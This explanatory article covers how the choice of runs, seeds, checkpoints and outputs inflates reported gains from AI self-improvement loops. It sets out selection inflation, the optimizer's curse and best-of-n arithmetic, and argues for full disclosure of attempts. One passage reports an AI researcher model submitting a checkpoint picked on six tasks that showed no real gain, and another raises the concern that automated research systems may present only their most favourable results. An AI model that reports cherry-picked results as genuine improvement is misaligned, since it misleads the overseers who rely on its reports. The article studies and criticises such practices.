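# How researchers' choice of runs, seeds and outputs shapes reported self-improvement results

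## Self-improvement loops and the choices made around them

A self-improvement loop is a procedure in which an AI system produces changes to itself, its successor, its training data or its tools, and keeps the changes that score well. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, include programs that rewrite a language model's instructions, agents that revise their own memory and tools, and searches that rewrite computer code. Papers about these loops usually present only the best run, agent or output, which people have often picked from a larger number. This selection affects both the reported score and how much of the gain the loop produced by itself.

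### One loop, followed through

Suppose a team builds an agent that repairs faulty computer programs. The agent consists of a language model and code that controls which files the model opens, how it edits them and when it runs the tests. The agent may rewrite this code, but the model stays the same. At the start, the agent completes 20 of 50 practice tasks.

In each round, the agent reads the record of its failures and changes some of its own code. The new version then attempts the same 50 tasks. The loop keeps the new version if it repairs more of them than the current version did, and discards it otherwise. After 40 rounds, the loop stops and returns the current version. Real systems are more elaborate, but Hu and Tang point out that they follow the same pattern: each proposed change is tested on a limited number of tasks and survives only if its score is higher.

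A run is one complete execution of the loop, from the first round to the last. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a second run will produce different rewrites and end with a different agent. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices, and changing only the seed gives another run of the same method. Even with the same seed, the way graphics processors schedule calculations can alter the outcome, according to *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of 44 practices that can undermine reported results.

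A checkpoint is a saved state of the system at some point in a run, such as the agent after round 10. If the loop trains the language model itself, the checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights. A candidate is any one of the options that a person or program chooses from. Each of the 40 rewrites is a candidate, and if the team makes several runs, each finished run is also a candidate.

The loop uses the 50 practice tasks, the validation set, to choose among candidates. The team has set aside 200 other tasks, the test set, to measure the final agent. The two sets have to differ because failures on the 50 tasks shape each rewrite, and the loop then uses the score on the same tasks to decide whether to keep it. After 40 rounds, the surviving version may suit those tasks better than it suits program repair in general. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues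 (2026) call this adaptive overfitting. In their experiments, up to 20.7 per cent of the changes that rival acceptance methods let through were false improvements. In the main study by Hu and Tang, loops with only 16 validation tasks ended with scores on those tasks 13 to 20 points above their accuracy on fresh ones.

### Where people choose

The loop in the example can run from round 1 to round 40 without anyone touching it, but the team still makes decisions around it. Most of these are sensible, and the team makes many of them after someone has looked at the scores.

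- Which settings to keep. The team has to fix the language model, the number of rounds, the size of the validation set and the wording of the instructions. It tries a few combinations in pilot runs and keeps the one that worked.
- Which runs to continue. Two runs show no progress after ten rounds, and the team ends them to save money.
- When to stop. The plan was 40 rounds, but the score is still climbing, so the team allows 20 more.
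- Which final agent to name. The team could take the last version from each run, or an earlier checkpoint. If it looks at the test scores of several checkpoints and names the highest, the test set has turned into a second validation set and no clean measurement remains.
- Which output to show. A reader of the paper will see one or two repaired programs. Somebody selected them from hundreds.
- Which metric to report, and on which tasks. The share of programs repaired at the first attempt, the share repaired within three attempts and the cost per repair are all defensible, and they may rank the agents differently.

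Leech and colleagues name the worst forms of several of these practices. A "golden seed" is the best of many seeds, "subset hacking" means narrowing a benchmark until one's own system wins, and "harness hacking" means choosing, after the fact, the evaluation code that favours one's own system. They consider some practices plausibly accidental, such as choosing the best prompt after seeing the results.

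For systems that do research, some choices come even earlier. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, separates setting the research area, formulating the question and selecting which outputs to report, and observes that in earlier demonstrations people kept control of the first and last. How people set the area may affect which questions the system proposes. Over Fujimura's 13 development runs, changes to one or two sentences of the instructions coincided with large shifts in what the agent proposed to study. When one version dropped the restriction to computer science and suggested societal problems, 14 of the 15 candidate questions were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions changed at the same time, so the runs were not a controlled test.

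### Loop selection and researcher selection

Loop selection is any choice made by following the loop's written rule, and researcher selection is any choice people make outside that rule, before, during or after the runs.

Suppose the rule in the example discards 34 of the 40 rewrites. The program that runs the loop makes every call to the language model, so its log includes the discarded rewrites, and a cost of $400 per run covers all 40. Now suppose the team made three full-length pilot runs to find good settings, then five proper runs, and published the best of the five. The paper correctly gives the cost of a run as $400, but the team spent $3,200. No log adds up the eight runs, because a person started each one separately, read the scores and decided what to do next. A bill for model usage does not include that person's judgement.

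Published costs often leave out some of the spending behind a result. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the cost of a single run of their self-rewriting coding agent as about $22,000. This figure leaves out the preliminary runs that informed one of its scoring thresholds. Ganesan (2026), in *Infinity Machine*, describes a research agent that one person operated on fourteen problems for about $180 in model usage. The paper states that its cost table excludes unrecorded spending on sessions that failed before they finished.

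A choice counts as loop selection only if the written procedure specifies how to make it. The choice in the example would have qualified if the team had written "make five runs and keep the one with the highest validation score" into the procedure beforehand and reported the resources used by all five.

One paper can involve both selection within the loop and choices about which runs to feature. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of a research agent and, by a fixed rule, keeps the version with the highest grade on hidden data. In one eight-day run, the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The 92 rejected rewrites are part of the work that run required. The abstract describes only this run, while the body of the paper adds that two other complete runs accepted two and four rewrites.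 Whatever the reason for featuring the run with seven, readers need all three counts to judge what the method usually yields.

### Selection inflation and misplaced credit

A selected result can mislead because its score overstates how good it is. Even when the score is accurate, the result can mislead if people selected it but readers credit the self-improvement loop.

Selection inflation is the amount by which a chosen candidate's measured score exceeds its true average because a person or rule chose it on the basis of that score. Suppose the five finished agents are equally good, and each would repair half of all such programs in the long run. The team tries them on 50 new tasks, and by luck alone they repair 22, 24, 25, 26 and 29. The team picks the agent that repaired 29 and reports a success rate of 58 per cent. On the next batch of tasks that agent should repair about 50 per cent,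 so selection inflation added about eight percentage points to the reported rate.

Picking the best result can overstate improvement whether a person or a program does the picking. In one experiment in *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for testing self-improvement, the language model Qwen3.8-27B was both the researcher and the model to be improved. It compared checkpoints on six tasks and submitted the one that did best, but the official evaluation showed no overall gain. One case isn't enough to tell whether the checkpoint scored well by chance or the six tasks were unlike the rest, but six tasks were plainly too few to choose by. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) raises the related concern that automated research systems can work through many candidate results far faster than a human team and present the most favourable.

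Selecting the best run can also give the loop too much credit. Suppose the five agents now really differ. Four of them repair 49, 50, 50 and 51 per cent of programs in the long run. In the fifth run, the loop found a better way of editing files early on, and the resulting agent repairs 60 per cent. The team selects this agent, measures it on the 200 test tasks and gets 60 per cent again. This score is not inflated, and the agent is worth having. But the claim that "the loop raised the success rate from 40 to 60 per cent" describes only one of the five runs. The runs ended at 52 per cent on average, so an ordinary run accounts for 12 of the 20 points gained, and making five runs and keeping the best accounts for the other eight. Measuring the agent again would not reveal this, because the 60 per cent score is accurate.

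Ganesan describes a system that gave each agent a named strategy, such as "conservative" or "data structure", and used a learning rule that was supposed to favour the strategies that succeeded. Over the first 16 runs, one strategy received all the reward, and the others received none in 11 tries. With only four to six draws per session, the rule had too little data to drop the useless strategies. The operator therefore replaced the strategies by hand for the mathematics and machine-learning problems. The first mathematics session afterwards produced one of the paper's main results, a quantum-computing decomposition with ten terms, compared with a best published bound of twelve.

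An exact calculation confirmed that result, so selection did not inflate it. Ganesan attributes the change of strategies to the operator, not to self-improvement. The system did derive one set of changes itself, but its acceptance check rejected them as too expensive, and every discovery came from the prompts and tools it started with. Ganesan ran no experiments without the operator's changes, so the size of the operator's contribution is unknown. Leech and colleagues describe the general failure to disclose such help as "reporting human judgment as system performance".

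### Claims of autonomous or compounding improvement

Misplaced credit matters little to someone who only needs a program-repair agent, because the agent works however the team found it. It becomes a problem when a paper presents the result as evidence about the loop, in particular that the loop improves a system without people or that its gains will build on one another.

If a team makes five runs and reports only the best, the result depends on all five runs and on someone's choice among them. Suppose the reported run gained 20 points and cost $400. A forecast that uses "20 points for $400" as the rate of progress will understate the cost by a factor of five, before counting pilot runs. It also assumes that the next generation will do as well without anyone reading the scores and picking the best run. To repeat the gain, the team would have to make another five runs and choose again.

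The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) holds that any reliance on external human oversight compromises the "self" in self-improvement. Applied literally, this would disqualify almost every experiment, because people nearly always choose the task and the metric. A more useful test is whether the next cycle would need the human choice again. By this test, a person who picks the best run in every generation is part of the improvement loop, while one who chooses a benchmark once at the start is not.

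By that test, the operator in Ganesan's main campaigns was part of what produced the results. After each session, the operator updated a table of what the agents had already measured, which was the main way information passed from one session to the next. Ganesan later added a mode in which no person acts between the launch and the finished report. All three runs in this mode tied the public record. The comparison is loose, because there were only three runs and the problems differed from the earlier ones, but it doesn't support the idea that the loop would have made the earlier discoveries without the operator.

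Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026) defend filtering outputs by hand in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*. Their system, The AI Scientist, writes complete research papers, one of which scored above the acceptance threshold at a conference workshop. The team "manually filtered the most promising outputs at each stage", but they argue that without filtering the system would still have produced the same papers, among others and at a greater total cost. This is a fair defence of the claim that the system can write such a paper. It does not cover how often the system does so or at what cost, because both depend on the outputs that the team filtered out.

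### When choosing the best is unobjectionable

A team that has five agents should use the best one. It may also report the best one, provided that it

- declares the choice, including who or what made it and on which scores
- gives the number of attempts, with abandoned runs and pilots included
- measures the chosen item afresh, on tasks that played no part in the choosing.

Measuring the chosen agent on fresh tasks corrects selection inflation but not misplaced credit. To avoid crediting the loop with the effect of selection, readers also need to know how the run was chosen and how many runs were made. In the example, the team could write that it made five runs after three pilots, kept the best by validation score, and found that this agent repaired 60 per cent of 200 fresh tasks, against an average of 52 per cent for all five. This would show how well the loop performs on average without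 understating the agent's performance.

Some recent papers meet part of this standard. Srikanth and colleagues re-measured their chosen agents on four benchmarks that were not used to select them. Fujimura reports all five evaluation runs and discloses the 13 development runs before them. Fujimura also discloses a departure from the registered plan. The pilot counts as one of the five only because of an amendment made after three of the later results were known. This disclosure lets readers decide how much to discount the results.

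Leech and colleagues believe that honest and sufficiently detailed reporting would make most of the practices in their catalogue acceptable, but they doubt that readers could understand the full record of a modern training process. The record of choices made around a self-improvement loop can be much shorter, because a reader mainly needs to know how many runs the team started and how it picked the one it shows.

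## What picking the best of many does to a score

The size of selection inflation depends mostly on how many candidates there were and how much chance affected each score. A reader who knows both can estimate how high the best score would have been if all the candidates had been equally good.

### The best of N equal candidates

We can treat a measured score as the candidate's true quality plus noise. True quality is the score the candidate would average over an unlimited supply of tasks, and noise is the luck of a particular test. Luck raises a score as often as it lowers it, so the score of a candidate picked without looking at the scores is right on average. We write s for the standard deviation of the noise, which measures its typical size.

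Suppose N candidates have the same true quality, like the five agents described earlier, and the noise in their scores is normally distributed and independent across candidates. On average, the winner's score then exceeds its true quality by s times the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, derives the distribution of this maximum. The highest of N draws is below a given value only if all N draws are, so its probability of being below that value is the probability for one draw raised to the power N. One draw is below 1.5 about 93 per cent of the time, so ten draws are all below it only about half the time. The winning score among ten equal candidates is therefore at least 1.5 s too high about half the time.

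| Candidates (N) | Expected excess, in units of s | Upper bound, √(2 ln N) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.79 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.45 |
| 80 | 2.43 | 2.96 |

The excess grows slowly with N. Going from 10 candidates to 80 raises it by a little more than half. But the excess is proportional to the noise, so a team that tries two candidates on a noisy test can end up with a larger excess than a team that tries 80 on a test with a fifth of the noise.

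The bound in the last column, s times the square root of 2 ln N, is easier to compute than the exact value. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) shows that the bound also holds for noise that isn't normally distributed, as long as extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution. The bound is loose for small N. With four candidates it gives 1.67, as Hu and Tang note, while the exact value is 1.03.

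### How noisy a pass rate is

Researchers score most agents by pass rate, the share of tasks an agent completes. If an agent completes each task with probability p and attempts n tasks, the standard deviation of its pass rate, also called the standard error, is √(p(1−p)/n). For an agent that repairs half of 50 programs, the standard error is 7.1 percentage points. The best of five such agents should score about 1.16 × 7.1 = 8.2 points too high, which matches the earlier example of a team that reported 58 per cent for an agent whose true rate was 50. Halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

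In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported fault in real software. They tested three language models, each with two versions of the surrounding agent code and two settings for randomness, and ran every combination ten times. Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Scores still varied when they set the model to always choose its most probable next word.

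In one combination, the ten runs averaged 23.9 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. Under the normal model, the expected best of ten is about 2.2 points above the average, and the best run was 2.5 points above it. A team that ran this agent ten times and published the top result would have reported a score more than two points above the average without changing the agent, and many papers claim about that much improvement for a new method.

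The standard-error formula would have given 1.9 points of noise here instead of the observed 1.4, because it includes the luck of which tasks ended up in the test. All ten runs faced the same tasks, and an easy set raises every copy's score without helping one copy beat another. The formula therefore somewhat overstates selection inflation for repeated runs of a single agent on a fixed set of tasks. The same reasoning does not carry over to agents that work differently, because a given set of tasks may happen to suit one of them.

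### A loop that improves nothing

Imagine a self-improvement loop whose rewrites have no effect. It produces 80 agents in turn, each of which truly solves 20 per cent of tasks, and scores each on 60 fresh tasks. The standard error is 5.2 points. The team then draws a best-so-far curve, which shows the highest score seen up to each step and so can never fall. Averaged over many such loops, the curve would pass through these values:

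| Agents tested | Best so far, 60 tasks each | Best so far, 200 tasks each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 2 | 22.9% | 21.6% |
| 5 | 26.0% | 23.3% |
| 10 | 27.9% | 24.4% |
| 20 | 29.6% | 25.3% |
| 80 | 32.5% | 26.9% |

With 60 tasks, the curve climbs from 20 to about 32 per cent. It rises quickly and then flattens, as it would for a real loop that had used up the easy improvements. Each of the first k agents is equally likely to have the highest score, so the chance that agent number k sets a new record is at most one in k. On average, the log would show up to four improvements after the first agent, most of them early, which would also look plausible. With 200 tasks per agent, the climb shrinks to about 7 points, still entirely due to luck.

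These figures use the normal approximation, but pass rates around 20 per cent have a slightly longer upper tail than a normal distribution. An exact calculation puts the best of 80 agents on 60 tasks nearer 33 per cent.

The shape of a best-so-far curve cannot show whether agents improved, because chance produces the same shape. A plot of every agent's score would show that this loop made no progress, because the scores would scatter around 20 per cent from beginning to end. Testing the final agent on new tasks would also give about 20 per cent. The team could also compare its curve with the one expected from the same number of unimproved agents.

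A lucky score can also make the loop reject a real improvement. Suppose the current agent scored 19 out of 60, and the next rewrite raises the true success rate from 20 to 25 per cent. The rewrite needs at least 20 successes to replace the current agent, and the chance of that is less than one in ten. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. When their loops used 16 tasks and replaced an agent that had itself won an earlier selection, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, while their model for fresh tasks predicts an excess of 9.7 points. Lock-in would produce such a shortfall, but their experiments did not isolate the cause.

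### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in decision analysis, in *The Optimizer's Curse*. When someone estimates the value of several alternatives and picks the one with the highest estimate, that alternative will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is right on average.

The proof, which Ben-Haim gives in a few lines, does not require a normal distribution or independent errors. The alternative with the highest estimate is chosen, so its estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best alternative, and its true value is no higher. Its estimate therefore exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best alternative's estimate exceeds its own true value. The second difference is zero on average, so the first cannot be negative on average. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What Causes Post-Decision Disappointment?*, add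 that the average overestimate is strictly positive whenever there is some chance of choosing the wrong alternative.

None of this makes it wrong to pick the highest scorer. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, argues that the mistake is taking the winner's estimate at face value. Its example is choosing between two options in each of many situations, then averaging the estimates of the chosen options. The errors do not cancel, because each choice biases the average upward. The same happens when a team picks the better of two agent versions separately on each of ten benchmarks. If the versions are equally good and each score carries 3 points of noise, the team will overstate its average by about 1.7 points. Adding benchmarks does not reduce this error, though it makes the average look more trustworthy.

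Outside computing, too, selection can account for most of the gap between expected and actual results. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö studied 5,610 highway contracts in California, most of which the state awarded to the lowest bidder. The work cost $2.77 billion more than the winning bids. Their model attributes about 67 per cent of the overrun to selection, with a 95 per cent interval from 49 to 82, and about 24 per cent to bids that were too low across the board. They used the losing bids as well as the winning ones to estimate these shares. In one of their simulations, an analysis of the winners alone attributed the whole gap to biased estimates, when the true share was 44 per cent. Someone who reads only about the best runs of a self-improvement loop has the same difficulty telling whether the high scores come from an evaluation that overrates every agent or from picking an agent whose score happened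 to be too high.

The curse is weaker when the alternatives' true values differ. With three equal alternatives, the expected overestimate is 0.85 s. It drops to 0.54 s if the true values lie 1 s apart, and to 0.21 s if they lie 2 s apart. The original paper gave 0.22 s and 0.05 s for the last two cases because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler reported in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007).

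### When some candidates really are better

The agents that come out of a real loop usually differ in quality, so a high score is partly deserved. How much of it is deserved depends on a ratio:

r = true variance / (true variance + noise variance)

The variance is the square of the standard deviation. If true quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the winner's real advantage over the average candidate is r times its measured advantage. Vilkkumaa and Liesiö use the same weight to correct estimates of value. r is one when the test has no noise and zero when every candidate is equally good, in which case the winner's whole measured advantage is luck.

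If ten candidates' true quality has a spread of 2 points and the test has 4 points of noise, their measured scores have a spread of √(4 + 16), or about 4.5 points, because variances add. The winner should measure 1.54 × 4.5, or about 6.9 points, above the average. True quality accounts for 4/20 of the variance, so r is 0.2 and the winner is really only about 1.4 points better than average. The other 5.5 points are selection inflation.

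A team with a larger budget could improve on this by testing more candidates or by giving each candidate more tasks. If it tests 80 candidates instead of ten, the winner will measure about 10.9 points above the average but really be 2.2 points better. If it keeps to ten candidates but gives each four times as many tasks, the noise halves, r rises to 0.5, and the winner measures about 4.4 points above the average and is again really 2.2 points better. The second plan achieves the same real gain with half as many task attempts in total, and it inflates the winner's score by 2.2 points instead of 8.7. A team that judged the plans by their measured winners would wrongly prefer the first.

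Hu and Tang estimated this ratio in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. They scored every rewrite on a large set of held-back tasks, chose winners using one part of the set and measured the winners on the rest. When they used 16 tasks to choose, the winner kept between 1 and 51 per cent of its measured lead over the other rewrites, depending on the language model and the type of task. Across nine settings, the ratio from the normal model differed from the observed one by 0.064 on average. The normal model somewhat overestimated how much of their lead the winners would keep, because a few rewrites were extremely bad. Such failures increase the spread of true quality without making the good rewrites easier to tell apart.

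The model's predictions were also accurate on average for the first change a loop accepted. With 16 tasks, the measured gain from that change was 9.1 points too high, and the model predicted 9.0. Predictions for individual settings were much further off. In one setting, the gain was 12.9 points too high and the model predicted 7.0. The model is therefore more useful for judging whether inflation could be serious than for correcting a particular score.

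Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, found the same pattern in searches for agent designs that answer competition mathematics questions. The winning designs scored more than 10 points lower on the test questions than on the questions used to choose them. Harder test questions explain part of this drop, since a simple hand-made design, which no search had selected, lost about 5 points. But when the researchers ran the winning designs ten times on the questions used to choose them, accuracy was still lower than the score recorded during the search, and harder questions cannot explain that difference.

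When candidates differ in quality, inflation falls faster than noise, because a more precise test also picks better winners. In the example above, halving the noise cut inflation from 5.5 points to 2.2. Hu and Tang's loops roughly fit this pattern. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current version's inflation was 13.6 points with 16 tasks, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. Each fourfold increase in tasks halves the noise, and the last one cut inflation by about three quarters. However, these loops used the same tasks in every round, which the simple model does not cover.

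### How repeated choosing builds up real gains

Breeders use the same arithmetic. The breeder's equation is R = h²S, where R is how far the offspring exceed the average of their parents' generation, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and S is how far the selected parents exceed that same average. If the parents exceed the average by 10 units and h² is 0.3, the offspring will exceed it by about 3. The offspring don't inherit the part of their parents' advantage that came from luck, so the next round of selection builds only on the heritable part.

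Researchers do something similar when they carry the best run into their next experiment. Suppose a team makes ten runs of a loop, keeps the agent with the highest score and starts ten new runs from it, for five rounds in all. Each run changes the agent's true quality at random, typically by 2 points up or down, so the loop produces no improvement on average. The noise in the scores is again 4 points. Without selection, the agent would on average end the five rounds where it began. With selection, it gains about 1.4 points of true quality per round and ends almost 7 points better.

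The loop made only random changes, and the team produced the 7-point gain by choosing five winners from 50 runs. A retest would confirm the gain, but a paper that showed only the five winning runs in order would look like a record of steady self-improvement. If the paper also added up the five measured leads, it would report a gain of 34 points instead of 7.

Random changes to a working agent tend to make it worse. After the first rewrite in each of Hu and Tang's loops, only 4 to 39 per cent of proposed rewrites were better than the version they would have replaced. Picking the best change has to make up for this harm before it can produce a gain. If the average change in the example made the agent 3 points worse, the best of ten would still score about 3.9 points higher than its parent, even though it was really 1.6 points worse.

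In theory, a loop could go on like this for many rounds and report progress in each. Hu and Tang prove this for the extreme case in which all rewrites are equally harmful and every round uses fresh tasks. In that case, testing more rewrites per round speeds up the decline, because it raises the chance that one will be accepted by luck. Their experiments only partly support this. In the setting where they expected a decline, the score used for selection rose by 12.5 points in loops with 16 tasks, though accuracy did not really improve. Accuracy ended 0.6 points below where it started, give or take 0.7, which is too small a drop to establish that the loops did harm.

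### Candidates that share their luck

This section has so far assumed that the candidates' errors are independent. Ben-Haim reproduces an example from the original optimizer's curse paper that shows why this matters. Two alternatives have the same value, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high three times out of four, so the higher estimate is usually an overestimate. If the two errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so choosing between them adds no inflation.

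Agents from one loop have partly correlated errors, since they face the same tasks and often descend from the same ancestor. If the errors of any two candidates have a correlation of ρ, the expected excess for equal candidates is √(1−ρ) times what it would be with independent errors. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the climb in the loop that improves nothing from 12.5 points to about 9. Hu and Tang found that 44 to 60 per cent of the error variance in a rewrite's measured gain was specific to that rewrite, and that competing rewrites shared the rest because they all had to beat the same version and faced the same tasks. An estimate of the excess that assumes independence will therefore usually be too high for closely related candidates.

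Similarity among the attempts also reduces the real gain from picking the best. Eighty near-copies of one agent differ little in real quality, so r is small and the best of them is hardly better than the average. A large number of attempts does not guarantee large inflation or a large real gain.

### Selection measured in bits

Information theory measures selection in bits, which don't depend on the scale of the score. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely options, and identifying one of N options takes at most log₂ N bits, which is 3.3 bits for ten candidates and 6.3 for 80. However much the researchers know about the candidates, a single choice adds only the winner's identity to the result, so it supplies at most log₂ N bits, and fewer if the choice is predictable. Bits from successive choices add up, so five rounds of picking one in ten can supply 16.6 bits, as much as one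 choice among 100,000 candidates.

The number of bits in a choice does not measure how valuable the choice is. One bit is enough to pick a working agent over a broken one, while picking one of 64 equally good agents takes six bits and improves nothing.

Russo and Zou prove that the average error of a selected score is at most s × √(2I), where I is the information that the choice carries about the noise, measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). When N equal candidates have independent noise, noise alone determines which one scores highest, so I is ln N, which gives the bound in the first table. Measuring the winner on fresh tasks removes the inflation because the choice carries no information about the new noise. I is also small when one candidate is far ahead of the others, because noise then has little effect on which one is chosen.

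A different calculation shows how far choosing moves the reported result from an ordinary one. In best-of-n sampling, a language model produces n outputs and a scoring rule keeps the highest-scoring one. This acts like a new model that favours high-scoring outputs. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) measures the difference between the two models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times likelier the new model makes each output than the old one did. With natural logarithms, the divergence is at most log n − (n−1)/n, which is about 2.0 bits for the best of ten and 4.9 bits for the best of 80.

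The formula follows from ranking outputs by score. If a share u of the original model's outputs score below a given output, best-of-n sampling makes that output n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. The logarithm of this factor is log n + (n−1) log u, and log u averages −1/n for the highest of n draws. The divergence is smaller than log n because part of the information in the choice is that the losing outputs all scored lower.

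Earlier papers treated the formula as exact. Beirami and colleagues disprove this with a model that has two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n sampling can at most make the good output certain, a shift of one bit, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases. The formula is close to exact when the model is unlikely to produce the same output twice in n draws. Complete runs of a self-improvement loop practically never produce the same agent twice, so the formula should be nearly exact for them.

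Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of n outputs beats a single new output with a probability of at most n/(n+1), because if no two scores tie, each of the n+1 outputs is equally likely to have the highest. The same holds for whole runs, so if a paper presents the best of five runs, someone who repeats the method perfectly, once, has a one in six chance of exceeding the published score.

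## Choosing among seeds and whole runs

### Identical runs with different results

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error from rewards, encountered this problem before self-improvement loops became common. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters*, Henderson and colleagues (2018) ran one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average learning curve. The curves were far enough apart to look like results from different algorithms.

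Averaging over runs reduces the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard deviation of √(2/5) × s, or 0.63 s. Averaging also doesn't correct for someone choosing which runs to include. The best five of ten equally good runs average 0.74 s above the true mean, and the worst five average the same amount below it.

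In *Data Deletions in AI Papers in Science since 2015*, the computer scientist Juyang Weng (2021) charges that the teams behind prominent AI papers trained many networks from different random starting weights, compared them on validation or test data, and reported only the luckiest. Weng calls this post-selection and considers it a form of testing on the training set, because data used to choose a network can no longer serve as an independent check on it. Weng recommends reporting the average performance of all the trained networks on a new test set, along with the minimum, quartiles, maximum and standard deviation.

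The evidence for the accusation is thin. The papers don't mention selection, and Weng infers from this that their authors selected on test data and asks for retractions on that basis. According to Weng, Geoffrey Hinton admitted on PubPeer, a website for discussing published papers, that a famous image-recognition paper he co-wrote had reported the "luckiest" network. Weng quotes only that one word, so it is hard to tell what Hinton conceded.

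Weng also notes that in the same paper, seven networks combined had an error rate of 15.3 per cent on the test set and 15.4 per cent on the validation set. Weng takes the lower test error as a sign that the team had used the test set for selection. But with 100,000 test images and 50,000 validation images, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 0.2 points, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.1 points in either direction.

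The argument about method does not depend on the accusation. Weng reasons that a customer cannot afford to train many systems and discard all but the luckiest. This objection is easy to answer for an image classifier, because the customer receives the finished network and never has to train one. But when an agent keeps learning after delivery, each customer starts a new run and gets whatever that run produces, so the average and the spread across runs matter more than the best result.

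### Why two runs of one loop diverge

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, normally drawing each at random from a list of likely candidates. Each choice depends on the text so far, so one different draw leads to other differences. Bjarnason and colleagues compared pairs of runs on the same programming tasks to find where they first differed. For one model at its recommended randomness setting, the median first difference was at the fifth token, about 0.5 per cent of the way through the attempt.

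Setting the model to always take its most probable token delayed the split but did not prevent it. For the same model, the median first difference moved to token 56. Computers round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks.

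In one of their examples, an agent with random sampling switched off was twice given the task of adding a method to a class in Django, a framework for building websites. The two attempts were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. As a result, the agent searched a single file in one attempt and put the new code in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory and solved the task.

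In an ordinary evaluation, this luck affects only the task where it occurs, but a self-improving agent may store the outcome and build on it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, saw this in agents that browse websites and write notes for later tasks. In some map tasks the route planner failed to load, so the agent estimated driving distances from coordinates, using a formula for the shortest distance between two points on a sphere. When the task was to check whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh airport, this estimate gave the correct answer, "yes", and the agent wrote a note recommending the method. Such a note appeared earlier in some runs than in others by chance, and the earlier it appeared, the more often the agent retrieved it afterwards.

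Chance changes in an agent's quality can accumulate when each round builds on the last. Suppose luck moves an agent's true quality up or down by about 2 points in each round, independently of other rounds, and the agent keeps the change. After 25 rounds, the standard deviation across runs would be 2 × √25, or 10 points. If each round started from the original agent instead, it would still be 2 points.

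Scores differ between finished runs because each evaluation involves some luck and because the runs produce different agents. A team that tests one finished agent ten times measures only the luck of the evaluation, so the error bar may be narrow even though another run of the loop would produce a much better or worse agent. To learn how reliable the loop is, the team has to run the whole loop again.

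### How many runs a small gain requires

Bjarnason and colleagues repeated runs on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 task attempts, and found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. They used these to calculate how many runs a fair comparison needs.

Suppose two agents differ by d points and each one's runs have a standard deviation of s. A team wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and accepts a 5 per cent chance of announcing one when none exists. Under the normal model, the number of runs it needs for each agent is

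n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (s/d)² ≈ 15.7 × (s/d)².

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the normal curve that correspond to the 5 per cent and 80 per cent requirements. Rounded up, the formula gives the numbers that Bjarnason and colleagues publish:

| Standard deviation across runs | Runs per agent to detect 1 point | 2 points | 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 36 | 9 | 2 |
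| 1.8 | 51 | 13 | 3 |

Solving for d gives the smallest gain that a given number of runs can detect. With a standard deviation of 1.5, it is about 3.4 points for three runs of each agent and about 5.9 points for one run of each. Both figures are optimistic because they assume that the team already knows the standard deviation, which can be estimated only roughly from three runs and not at all from one.

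The agents in this experiment did not change themselves, so the table shows only random variation from the evaluation. A self-improvement loop adds variation because it can produce a different agent each time it is run. If the differences between those agents have a standard deviation of 2 points, the combined standard deviation is √(1.5² + 2²), or 2.5 points. Detecting a 2-point gain over a method with the same standard deviation would then take 25 runs of each method instead of nine.

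### Three runs of two self-improving agents

Ye and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to test two methods that let an agent learn from a stream of tasks without changing the language model. In Agent Workflow Memory, the agent summarises each successful attempt as a short procedure and reads all the stored procedures before every new task. In ReasoningBank, the agent draws more general lessons from both successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones. The researchers told the model that wrote these procedures and lessons whether each attempt had truly succeeded, which is better information than earlier experiments provided.

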